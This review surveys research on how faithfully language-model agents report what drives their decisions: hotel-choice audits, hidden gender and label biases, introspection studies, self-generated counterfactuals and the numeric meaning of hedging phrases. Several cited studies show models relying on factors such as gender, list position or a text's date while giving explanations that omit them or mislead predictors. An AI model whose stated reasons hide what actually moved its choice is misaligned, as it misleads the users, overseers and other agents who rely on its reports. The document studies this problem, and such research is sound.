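Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, studied models with whatever preferences they already had. The twelve models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on a laptop, to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, both released in 2026. In each of 3,024 trials, a model recommended one of five fictional hotels and gave a reason in a sentence or two. The researchers randomised seven features of every hotel and its place in the list. They compared each factor's share of the influence on the choices with how often the reasons mentioned it.

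Guest rating and price had the most influence. A rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0. The rank correlation between how often a model mentioned a factor and how much that factor influenced its recommendations was positive for every model, ranging from .59 to .85, so the order of priorities in the models' stated reasons was roughly correct.

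The errors were in the smaller factors. A hotel's place in the list accounted for 4.1% of the influence, but no more than 0.7% of reasons mentioned it. The number of reviews accounted for 9.4% and was also rarely mentioned. Membership of a hotel chain accounted for only 2.0%, but one model mentioned it in 55% of its reasons.

A rank correlation is not very sensitive to omissions like these. If a model ranked the eight factors perfectly, except that it put list position last instead of fifth, its rank correlation would still be .86, higher than any model in the audit achieved.

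An omission this small could still matter to a group of agents. Being first in the list was worth about $12 a night on average, and it gave hotels an advantage of about 26 percentage points with Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a dozen buying agents built on that model receive the same list of suppliers, they will all tend to favour the first one, and that supplier will not learn from their reports to expect extra orders.

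The weights also depended on the customer. An eco-certificate was worth about $65 a night when the models were choosing for an environmentally minded couple, and about $37 when they were choosing for a family on a budget. A weight that an agent reports while serving one customer may therefore be quite inaccurate for the next.

Baig and Ali are affiliated with the Saudi company Fandaqah, and Baig and Gillani with Hamdard University in Karachi. They fixed their design and analysis plan before collecting the main data, but the plan treated the comparison with stated reasons as exploratory. Oddly, at a setting that normally produces some variation, eight of the eleven models they retested made the same choice in all five repeats of each of the 108 tests. Cached responses could explain this and wouldn't necessarily distort the weights, but it would be good for another group to repeat the audit.

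The audit also counted mentions, an indirect substitute for stated weights. Freedman and Toni had models choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each described by four attributes, and asked them directly which attribute mattered most. Their answer matched the attribute with the most influence in the regression 61% of the time, ranging from 37% for GPT-5-nano choosing software to 85% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies.

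The regression could have been wrong in some of these cases, so Freedman and Toni fitted other statistical models to the choices. They also tested how the choices changed when they removed a single attribute or set it to the same level in both options. The overall pattern remained the same. The choices were predictable, but the attribute a model named matched the one inferred from its choices only part of the time.

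Reasoning before answering seems to help. It raised the match on all three topics for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B. The reasoning version of the fourth model, Ministral-3-14B, did worse than the ordinary version on all three.

### Influences that explanations leave out

Models can use gender, a more serious factor than list position, without mentioning it. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. In both versions, its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

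To measure such gaps, the researchers had GPT-4o edit one concept in a question at a time, and they collected 50 answers to each version from the model under test. The effect of an edit is a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

effect = sum over answers of P(after the edit) × log[P(after the edit) / P(before)]

An edit that changes nothing has an effect of zero. For the nurse question, swapping the genders has an effect of about 0.42. The faithfulness score is the correlation between each concept's effect and how often the explanations present it as influential.

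On questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5's explanations scored .75 for faithfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's .62 and GPT-4o's .56. On medical exam questions, the scores were .50, .30 and .34. In one medical case, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at .32, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of only .07. Matton and colleagues used only 30 questions per task, and the plausible range for GPT-4o on the medical questions runs from .05 to .65, so we can't conclude from these scores that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the most faithful.

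Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested models that judge which of two answers or stories is better. They attached made-up labels to the two texts, such as "written in 1950" and "written in 2025", and then swapped the labels. The verdict shift is the resulting change in how often the model picked the first text. Some of their results:

| Judge | Label | Texts | Verdict shift | Explanations that mention the label |
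|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | 3 points | 46% |

With ethnicity, as with hotel chains, the model often mentioned something that barely affected its verdicts. The same model mentioned the date much more often when judging factual answers than when judging stories, where it did so only 5% of the time even though the date shifted its verdicts by 29 points. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) also reports differences between tasks. How often models cited a factor tracked its measured influence closely when they were recommending advisors, but less closely when they were checking prompts for risks.

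When software turns agents' reports into numbers, it would be safer to record the weight of an unmentioned factor as unknown and measure it than to enter zero. For GPT-4o and the date label, a zero would miss a 30-point effect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents a pipeline that automates part of the search for such factors. Language models propose factors that might matter, and the pipeline then varies each one and keeps those that change decisions but rarely appear in the reasoning.

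Removing a factor can also miss its influence. If price and rating both favour the same hotel strongly enough, the choice stays the same when either one is removed, so both appear to have no influence. The randomised hotel trials avoid this problem by averaging over thousands of combinations.

### Do models know their weights or recite the usual ones?

Stated and measured weights may partly agree because models have some access to the weights behind their own choices, or because they recite what usually matters in decisions of that type. Recited weights would be nearly useless as messages. A coordinator could get them by asking any model what buyers generally care about, and they would be least accurate for agents with unusual priorities, whose reports the coordinator most needs.

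*Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (Li, Xu and Li, 2025) at first seems to provide strong evidence that models recite which features generally predict an outcome rather than report which ones affect their own predictions. The researchers had nine models predict outcomes such as income or diabetes from tables of data and rank the features by importance. They then removed each feature in turn and measured how much accuracy fell. For GPT-4.1-mini on the diabetes data, the stated ranking had a correlation of .91 with the features' statistical association with the outcome, but −.10 with their effect on the model's own accuracy.

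But the prompt asked for each feature's importance "for predicting the target variable". That is a question about diabetes rather than the model's own decisions, and GPT-4.1-mini answered it well. The low correlation between its ranking and its behaviour may also be partly noise. On the income data, the effects of removing different features had a standard deviation of only about .01 for this model, so their ranking could easily change from one run to the next. DeepSeek-Llama-8B showed the opposite pattern on diabetes, where its ranking had a correlation of .95 with its own behaviour and −.29 with the statistics.

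Asking a model where its numbers came from gives further evidence of reciting. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), a model had to decide whether two database records described the same thing. When asked about its scores, it wrote that it had ranked the features using domain knowledge, and in some answers it called the scores "illustrative placeholders". These accounts are also self-reports, so they may be no more reliable than the scores.

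Three kinds of experiment can separate the two readings better than a plain comparison of stated and measured weights.

Plunkett and colleagues used random weights, which no one could guess, and an untrained control. Together these rule out simple reciting, but they leave open a third possibility, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes and Plunkett and colleagues also acknowledge. Training on Macbeth's choices may have stored a fact about Macbeth, such as a dislike of high ceilings, and the model may retrieve that fact when asked, without examining how it decides. This doesn't matter to a coordinator as long as the fact is true, but later training or new instructions could change the agent's choices without changing the stored description.

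Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the random-weights design on Qwen3, a family of models whose internals researchers can inspect. A model can evidently learn to follow a set of preferences well before it can describe them. After 1,000 steps of training on choices, the weights the 32-billion-parameter model used in its choices correlated with the intended ones at .82, but the weights it reported correlated with those it used at only .25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to .92 and .83, although the model had not been trained to report its weights.

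Atkinson and colleagues then created 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in the accuracy of their reports, and they scored how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two sets of scores was .34 in the accurate reporters and .08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean identical. This suggests that accurate reports draw partly on the same stored preferences as the choices, so a change to those preferences should affect both. But the researchers selected pairs with very accurate and very inaccurate reports, so it's unclear how well this measure would sort ordinary agents.

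If a model has special access to its own workings, it should predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same record of that behaviour. Results are mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one experiment in which the model did predict itself better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each predicted itself no better than it predicted the other.

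Model size may explain some of the disagreement. Atkinson and colleagues found that only the largest of their Qwen3 models began to report its trained preferences accurately. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models learned to choose almost as well as the largest, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with the weights they actually gave each factor. The much larger models that companies would use as agents could therefore have an advantage in predicting their own choices even if 8-billion-parameter models do not.

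Where an outsider does as well as the agent on the outsider test, a coordinator with a record of the agent's past choices could estimate the weights from that record instead of asking the agent. Competing firms are unlikely to share such records, so for their agents a report with a correlation of .54 may still be the best information available.

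## Can a model say what change would alter its decision?

An agent may correctly report that price matters most in its choice of supplier but be unable to report the price at which it would switch. Reporting that switching point is the closest thing to a full sensitivity report that researchers have tested. In these tests, a model makes a decision and then changes the input so that it would have decided the other way. Researchers call the changed input a self-generated counterfactual.

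*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model classifies a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, and a doctor asks what would have to be different for it to classify him as low risk. The model answers that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough. This answer should be valid, meaning that the model does classify the altered patient as low risk in a fresh conversation. It should also be minimal, meaning that no smaller change would have worked. If the model already classifies the patient as low risk at 130, its answer of 110 is valid but gives the doctor little information about the blood pressure at which the classification changes.

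### Mapping every decision

Checking validity takes only one more run of the model. To check minimality, a researcher has to know every point at which the model's decision changes, so Mayne and colleagues built three tasks small enough to try every possible input:

- Income: does a person earn more than $50,000, given their age (17 to 96) and one of 24 levels of education? There are 1,920 combinations.
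- House prices: is a house worth more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors? There are 1,600 combinations.
- Heart disease: does a patient have it, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol? There are 1,936 combinations.

Seven models answered every question: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. This gave the researchers a complete record of each model's decisions. The answers didn't need to be correct. The researchers then asked each model to revise each input so that its answer would have been the opposite, and looked up the model's recorded answer to the revised input.

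They measured the size of a revision with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results over all p features:

d = (1/p) × sum over features of |change in the feature| / (range of the feature)

Removing one bedroom from a house changes that feature by a quarter of its range, which runs from 1 to 5. With the other three features unchanged, the distance is 0.25 / 4, or about 0.06. The excess distance is the distance to the model's revised input minus the distance to the nearest input that reverses its decision, so it is zero for a perfect answer.

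### Too far, or not far enough

The researchers worded the request in two ways, asking either for any change that would reverse the decision or for the smallest one. These are averages over the seven models, calculated from the results for each model:

| Task | Request | Decision reversed | Excess distance, if reversed | Nearest point found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
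| Income | Smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | Any change | 96% | 0.36 | under 1% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 98% | 0.36 | under 1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When asked for any change that would reverse their decisions, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but the changes were much larger than necessary. On the income task, a model that changed age by 20 years more than it needed to and left education unchanged would have an excess distance of 0.13. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house on the list, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, which doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

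To get the smallest change, the researchers explained how they would measure it and told the models to land just beyond their own decision boundaries. With these instructions, most of the revisions were too small to reverse the decision. Across the three tasks, the models found the nearest point beyond the boundary 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. Success at reversing the decision varied widely, from 10% for the larger DeepSeek model to 67% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the income task.

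The small excess distances in the "smallest change" rows are weaker evidence of precision than they seem, because they cover only the attempts that worked. A model that always makes a tiny change will succeed when the input is already close to the boundary, and those successes will make it look precise. Mayne and colleagues did not measure how far short the failed attempts fell, so a listener can't correct for the error by adding a standard margin.

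### Why the models miss

The researchers tested whether the models failed because they had no stable boundary to find. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer the income questions again under 50 different wordings. Its answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its failed revisions failed under all 50.

Poor arithmetic explains only some of the errors. Mayne and colleagues gave the models a house and asked which of four others was nearest to it by Gower's distance, where guessing would score 25%. The four models that didn't reason before answering scored between 58% and 72%, so poor arithmetic may have contributed to their errors. But o3 scored 100% and still found the nearest point on the house-price task only 24% of the time.

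The models also don't seem to try to predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 reasoning traces (the working that a model writes before its answer) from the larger DeepSeek model. The traces discussed what makes houses expensive in general, but none considered what the model would say about the revised house. GPT-4.1-mini did something similar when it ranked what predicts diabetes, but that prompt invited a general answer, whereas these prompts explicitly asked for a revision that would change "your answer".

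Telling the DeepSeek model to predict its own answers raised its validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The instructions set out a six-step plan in which the model had to consider at least five revised houses and predict its answer for each. In one trace, it started from a 10,000-square-foot house with five bedrooms and four bathrooms and concluded that removing 500 square feet would probably bring the price below $1.5 million. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models are bad at predicting their own answers because training never rewards them for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation.

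These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones make similar mistakes on an easier question. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models a yes-or-no question about whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to one arithmetic problem. Both said that adding a short misleading statement to the problem wouldn't change their answer, but it changed to 622 in nine of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini.

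That is a single example. Zeng and colleagues also show that raw scores on such questions can overstate a model's ability. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. They therefore subtract the score of a simple rule based only on how often the model's answers change, without using any details of the case. By this measure, several of the most capable models did worse on the yes-or-no question than smaller ones.

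Larger models were more successful at rewriting text to reverse their own classifications. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, edit film reviews and pairs of sentences in this way. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link with ability, though they tested no very small models.

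The tasks also differ in what information they require. Replacing "terrible" with "great" will reverse most judgements of a review, so a model can succeed without being able to estimate how much criticism would make it judge a review negative. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived the edit, which doesn't show how far the edit went past the boundary. But they did find a trade-off like the one in the table. When a model had to identify the reasons for its decision before editing, its edits became smaller but reversed the decision less often.

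### Explanations that help others predict

Mayne and a mostly new team later reached a more favourable verdict with a test that asks less of the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the model answers a question and explains its answer, but doesn't have to find a switching point. A second model, the predictor, guesses how the first will answer a slightly different question. The researchers compare the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation, and call the result the normalised simulatability gain:

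gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%, which is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removed.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In six of the datasets, the two questions in each pair were records that differed in at most two features. The gain, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 11% to 37% across the models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which included human predictors, also had positive results. But in the larger study, predictors who had read the explanations were still wrong in more than one case in six for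 every model.

Some explanations were worse than useless. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a gain of −30%, so predictors would have done better without them. Across all the datasets, between 5% and 15% of a model's explanations were what the researchers call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. (Some of those predictors may have been wrong anyway.)

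In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it made the car swerve and kill the men. Another agent relying on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice in the second case.

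### Would an outsider's explanation do as well?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

One case shows how another model's explanation can mislead a predictor. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both judged that an employee would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time there, and Claude on her low salary and junior position. When the researchers gave her a longer tenure and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers after reading each model's own explanation, but got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

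On average, a model's own explanations produced a gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than borrowed ones. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, which is information about itself that a model has and an outside observer lacks. But the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones, so borrowed explanations produced 88% as much gain. In the other four families, they produced between 91% and 95% as much.

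The outsiders were also at a disadvantage because they were explaining their own answers and knew nothing about how the other model usually behaves. Outsiders that have learned from a record of a model's behaviour can do as well as the model itself, as they did in the training experiment in *Would this change your answer?* Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models to make such predictions, and Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. A different pair of models, however, showed an advantage for self-prediction.

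Even a clear advantage in self-prediction would be hard to interpret. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that critics of such results argue that models are generally better at predicting models similar to them, and that every model is most similar to itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which covers twelve models and nine benchmarks, is more sceptical and concludes that what models say about themselves is generic.

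The evidence that models have privileged self-knowledge is mixed, and any advantage from such knowledge is probably modest. Even so, agents' explanations can reveal that one agent's decision is sensitive to tenure and another's to salary.

### Direction without a threshold

The poor results on switching points are compatible with the better results on explanations, because an explanation can improve predictions without identifying a switching point. To predict GPT-5.2's answer about the employee, a predictor only needed to know that tenure mattered a lot. The researchers had sorted numbers into bands, and the second record moved her from 0–2 years at the company to 3–5. The predictor did not have to estimate how many years it would take to change GPT-5.2's answer.

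Predictors also gained a lot from learning which changes would not matter. Without explanations, they expected models to change their answers too often. When a model had kept its answer, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly expected a change 35% of the time, and explanations reduced this to 18%. If models kept their answers in half of the pairs, correcting these mistakes would account for between 56% and 79% of the improvement in accuracy, depending on the predictor, and the share would be higher if models kept their answers more often. The two strongest predictors made fewer of these mistakes without explanations, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

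Suppose an agent now pays $10 a unit and says it would change supplier above $11, when it would really stay until $14. A listener who believes this will correctly predict what the agent does at four of six prices: right at $9, $10.50, $16 and $20, and wrong at $12 and $13. The listener would get a perfect score on a test that left out prices between $11 and $14, but a supplier deciding how much to charge needs to know what the agent would do in that range.

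The likely error in an agent's report of what would make it switch depends on how it was asked. If asked for any change that would make it switch, the agent will probably name one that is large enough, but a much smaller change might also be enough. For example, a customer who tells a supplier "I would leave if you raised prices by 30%" might also leave at 20%. If the supplier instead asks for the smallest rise that would make the customer leave, the answer is likely to be too low. The customer might say 3% but would actually stay at that price, so the supplier might forgo a rise it could have made.

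The true switching point might lie between a model's answers to the two questions. This approach is most promising when only one condition varies, because with several, the two answers could change different conditions. Mayne and colleagues didn't test it, and the gap between the answers could be too wide to be very useful.

Models may also place a threshold on a single condition more accurately than these results suggest. On the house-price task, they had to choose which of four features to change and by how much, and they did better on the income task, which has only two features. The prompts also told the models to reply with only the revised data, so those without a separate reasoning stage couldn't reason before answering. But a purchasing agent deals with far more than four conditions, and a change in any of them could move the price at which it switches.

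Training helps more with yes-or-no predictions than with open-ended explanations. *Would this change your answer?* describes training two Qwen models on the measured effects of edits to their prompts. Both then roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same transcripts, at predicting whether an edit would change their behaviour. When the researchers instead trained the models to write explanations, these helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because many of their confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour were wrong.

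For an agent with this kind of training, it may be safer to ask "Would you switch at $12?" than to let it choose the number. But gains from training don't always carry over to new questions. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a gain of 35 percentage points on prompts with a planted hint, but only 2 on more general questions.

### Are these tests fair to self-explanations?

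In *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper with no experiments, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations that language models write about themselves. They give three main reasons an explanation could wrongly fail such a test. A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can change its answer. And when researchers alter an input, the model may ignore the alteration and rely on what it learned in training, or react to something artificial in the new text.

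*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports checks on how much randomness and prompt wording affect its results. For randomness, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the gain for an ideal predictor that always guesses a model's most common answer. That gain would be 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the measured gains were about 35% for both. Randomness therefore accounts for roughly a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's. Rewording the prompts made little difference to Qwen's gain, which stayed between 26% and 30% on the three datasets tested.

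The objection about artificial inputs applies less to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which mostly used existing records, than to the tests of switching points. Mayne and colleagues needed every combination of features, so one of their houses has five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors in 500 square feet. We may learn little about how a model treats ordinary houses from its decision boundaries among houses like this one.

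Part of the objection doesn't matter for agents that must coordinate, though. Herrewijnen and colleagues ask whether an explanation reflects the model's decision process, but a supplier only needs to know whether its customer will leave at $12. If the customer says it will leave but stays, the report was wrong, whatever happened inside the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

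An agent's choices can vary between runs at the same price. If it changes supplier in 30% of runs at $12 and 80% of runs at $14, it has no single switching point, so an accurate report would give the range of prices over which its choice shifts. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a perfectly faithful model would mention this kind of uncertainty in its explanations, but the researchers never saw a model do so.

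## How are phrases turned into numbers?

An agent can report that it "might" change supplier at $12 when its choice varies between runs and it can't name an exact switching price. Another agent may write that it is "strongly" price-sensitive, or that it would order "somewhat" more. A coordinator needs a procedure that gives each phrase a number before it can add such reports.

Most of the research concerns probability phrases, such as "likely" or "possible". Psychologists have asked people to put numbers on these since at least the 1960s. Researchers who test language models convert phrases to numbers using either these human ratings or a rough scale of their own, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models express doubt.

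### Looking the phrase up in a table

The simplest procedure is a lookup table. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined four earlier sources into a table of 115 English phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They used a source's averages where it gave them, took the midpoint of any range, and rescaled seven-point ratings to run from 0 to 1. In the table, "very likely" is 85%, "likely" 66%, "possible" 46% and "unlikely" 20%. If a message contains several phrases, they average the values, because earlier experiments found that listeners do roughly the same.

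People disagree widely about what these phrases mean. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences in which someone believed something was, say, "likely", and asked how probable that person thought it was, in steps of five percentage points. On average across 14 phrases, the most common answer accounted for only 28% of responses. Interpretations also vary with the subject. Ulmer and colleagues describe a study in which people took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, although the two were equally common.

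A table can also give different values to messages that amount to the same thing. The 115-phrase table sets "likely" at 66% and "unlikely" at 20%, so an order that is "likely" to go ahead has a 66% chance of doing so, but one that is "unlikely" to fall through has an 80% chance. If two retailers had the same expectations about a 100-unit order, one could therefore add 66 units to a wholesaler's forecast and the other 80 because they worded their messages differently.

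Models interpret these phrases much as people do, with some exceptions. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models ten times each for the value of 11 phrases and compared the answers with a 1990 synthesis of 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people and matched people's values almost perfectly for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave the other phrases higher values than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people. The models' answers also varied most from one model to another for this phrase.

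Suppose ten retailers each tell a wholesaler that an order for 100 units is "possible". The wholesaler would expect 370 units in total using the 1990 figure, 510 using the models' average, and 460 using the table that Duan and colleagues compiled. Averaging the reports doesn't help, because the same table converts every report, so the average stays the same however many retailers there are. To find out which estimate is closest, the wholesaler would have to know how often retailers who call an order "possible" go on to place it, and surveys of readers don't contain that information.

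### From number to phrase and back

Phrases could still work as a code if the sender and the receiver used them in the same way. To test whether a single model is consistent, Petridis and colleagues gave it a probability from 0 to 100 and asked for a phrase that described it. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number the phrase stood for. They repeated this five times for each of 30 random numbers and measured the average distance between the original number and the one the model gave back.

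Some error is unavoidable, because models use a limited set of values. If a model uses k evenly spaced values, each one covers a band 100/k points wide. The average number in a band is a quarter of the band's width from the middle, so the smallest possible average error is 25/k. A model that always answers 50 uses one value and has an error of 25, which makes 25 a useful benchmark for phrases that carry no information. These are some of the results:

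| Model | Different values used | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Four of the 19 models, all small, did worse than a constant answer of 50. Mistral 7B's final numbers matched the original ones no better than shuffled numbers would have. The best models lost only four or five points, much less than the 14-point gap between the models' and people's readings of "possible".

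This is encouraging for groups of agents that all run on the same capable model. It is weaker evidence about mixed groups, because Petridis and colleagues never had one model interpret another's phrase. A model that consistently swapped the meanings of "likely" and "unlikely" would do well on the round trip but mislead every other agent.

When asked to explain each number, most models gave steadier answers from one attempt to the next, but their answers differed more from those of other models. So explanations might help if one model interprets all the reports, and do harm if every agent uses its own model. Explanations also introduced some strange mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale, and in one explanation it gave "impossible" a 90% chance. The open model gpt-oss-20b sometimes estimated how likely the prompt's wording was to occur in ordinary text.

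### Fitting a table to the agent's own record

A coordinator could instead work out what an agent's phrases mean from what happened when it used them. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong et al., 2025) defines a phrase's value as the percentage of a model's answers that are correct when it uses the phrase. If GPT-4o is right in 80% of the answers in which it says "fairly certain", the phrase's value is 80%.

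They calculated these values for seven models on seven sets of questions. When they applied the values to new questions from the same set, the average gap between the values and the models' accuracy was 8 points. On a different set of questions, the gap was 18 points, slightly worse than when they asked the models for a percentage. The ranking of the phrases also changed a lot from one set to another.

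Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, repeated the exercise with 13 mostly newer models. They compared the phrases with how consistently a model repeated its answer when asked again, so a model could do well by hedging when it was unsure, even if its answers were wrong. The pattern was similar, with GPT-5's average error rising from 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 for questions of the same kind to 0.26 for other kinds. Different phrases also had similar values, so switching from one to another conveyed little.

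For most models in this study, the ranking of phrases seemed fairly stable across subjects largely because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When they left it out, Qwen3-32B's rank correlation between subjects fell from .88 to .27. A table fitted to a retailer's messages about groceries could therefore be quite wrong for its messages about electronics.

Duan and colleagues developed a more elaborate fitting method, VOCAL, after finding that their human table sometimes failed. They judged a table by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The human table did better than guessing in seven of eight tests. In the eighth, where GPT-4o answered school maths problems, the table scored 0.41, so GPT-4o's wrong answers tended to contain slightly more confident phrases than its correct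 ones.

VOCAL gives each phrase i a value cᵢ between 0 and 1. The value of an answer, c, is the average over the phrases it contains, and z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The method then looks for the values that minimise:

average over answers of [−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c)] + γ × sum over pairs of phrases of Wᵢⱼ(cᵢ − cⱼ)²

The first part penalises high values on wrong answers and low values on correct ones. If every answer contained exactly one phrase and there were no second part, the best value for a phrase would be the model's accuracy when using it, which is how Liu and colleagues defined it. The second part, meant for rare phrases, pulls the values of similar phrases together. Wᵢⱼ is the similarity of two phrases, and γ sets the strength of the pull.

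Fitting raised GPT-4o's score on the maths problems from 0.41 to about 0.6, and other tests showed smaller gains. On science questions, tables fitted to one model also worked fairly well for others, with scores between 0.60 and 0.72. But a table can be useful for ranking answers even if its individual values make little sense. Here are some of the values fitted to GPT-4o on the science questions:

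| Phrase | Human table | Fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| "very likely" | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| "likely" | 0.66 | 0.00 |

Taken literally, the result means that GPT-4o is always wrong when it says "likely". Duan and colleagues treat these differences as evidence that models and people use the phrases differently. Too little data seems at least as plausible an explanation. They took only 300 training questions from each dataset, so "likely" may have appeared in just a few answers that happened to be wrong.

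Three different phrases, "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely", also ended up with the same value, 0.355, which suggests that the data hardly distinguished them. The pull between similar phrases may not help much. VOCAL measures similarity by the three-item sequences that two phrases share, so if the items are letters, "likely" and "unlikely" count as very similar.

A wholesaler fitting such a table would face the same shortage. If a retailer has called an extra order "likely" 20 times and placed it on 13 of those occasions, the phrase translates to 65%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Getting the error below 5 points would take about 100 uses of that one phrase.

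### Scoring the whole sentence

A table of phrases doesn't cover a sentence such as "I'd be surprised if we needed more", which expresses doubt without using a listed phrase. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a small language model to score whole sentences. They had four large models write answers with varying confidence, and paid people to rate 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100. On 1,622 test sentences, the trained model had a mean squared error of 51 against the average human rating (a typical error of about 7 points), compared with 183 (about 14 points) for GPT-5 with a simple prompt.

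The comparison favours the trained model, which had learned from the same kind of sentences and the same pool of raters used in the test. The researchers also discarded ratings far from the average for each confidence level, keeping 12,762 of 50,000, so the test measures agreement with ratings that vary much less than people's actual opinions. Tao and colleagues accept that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple."

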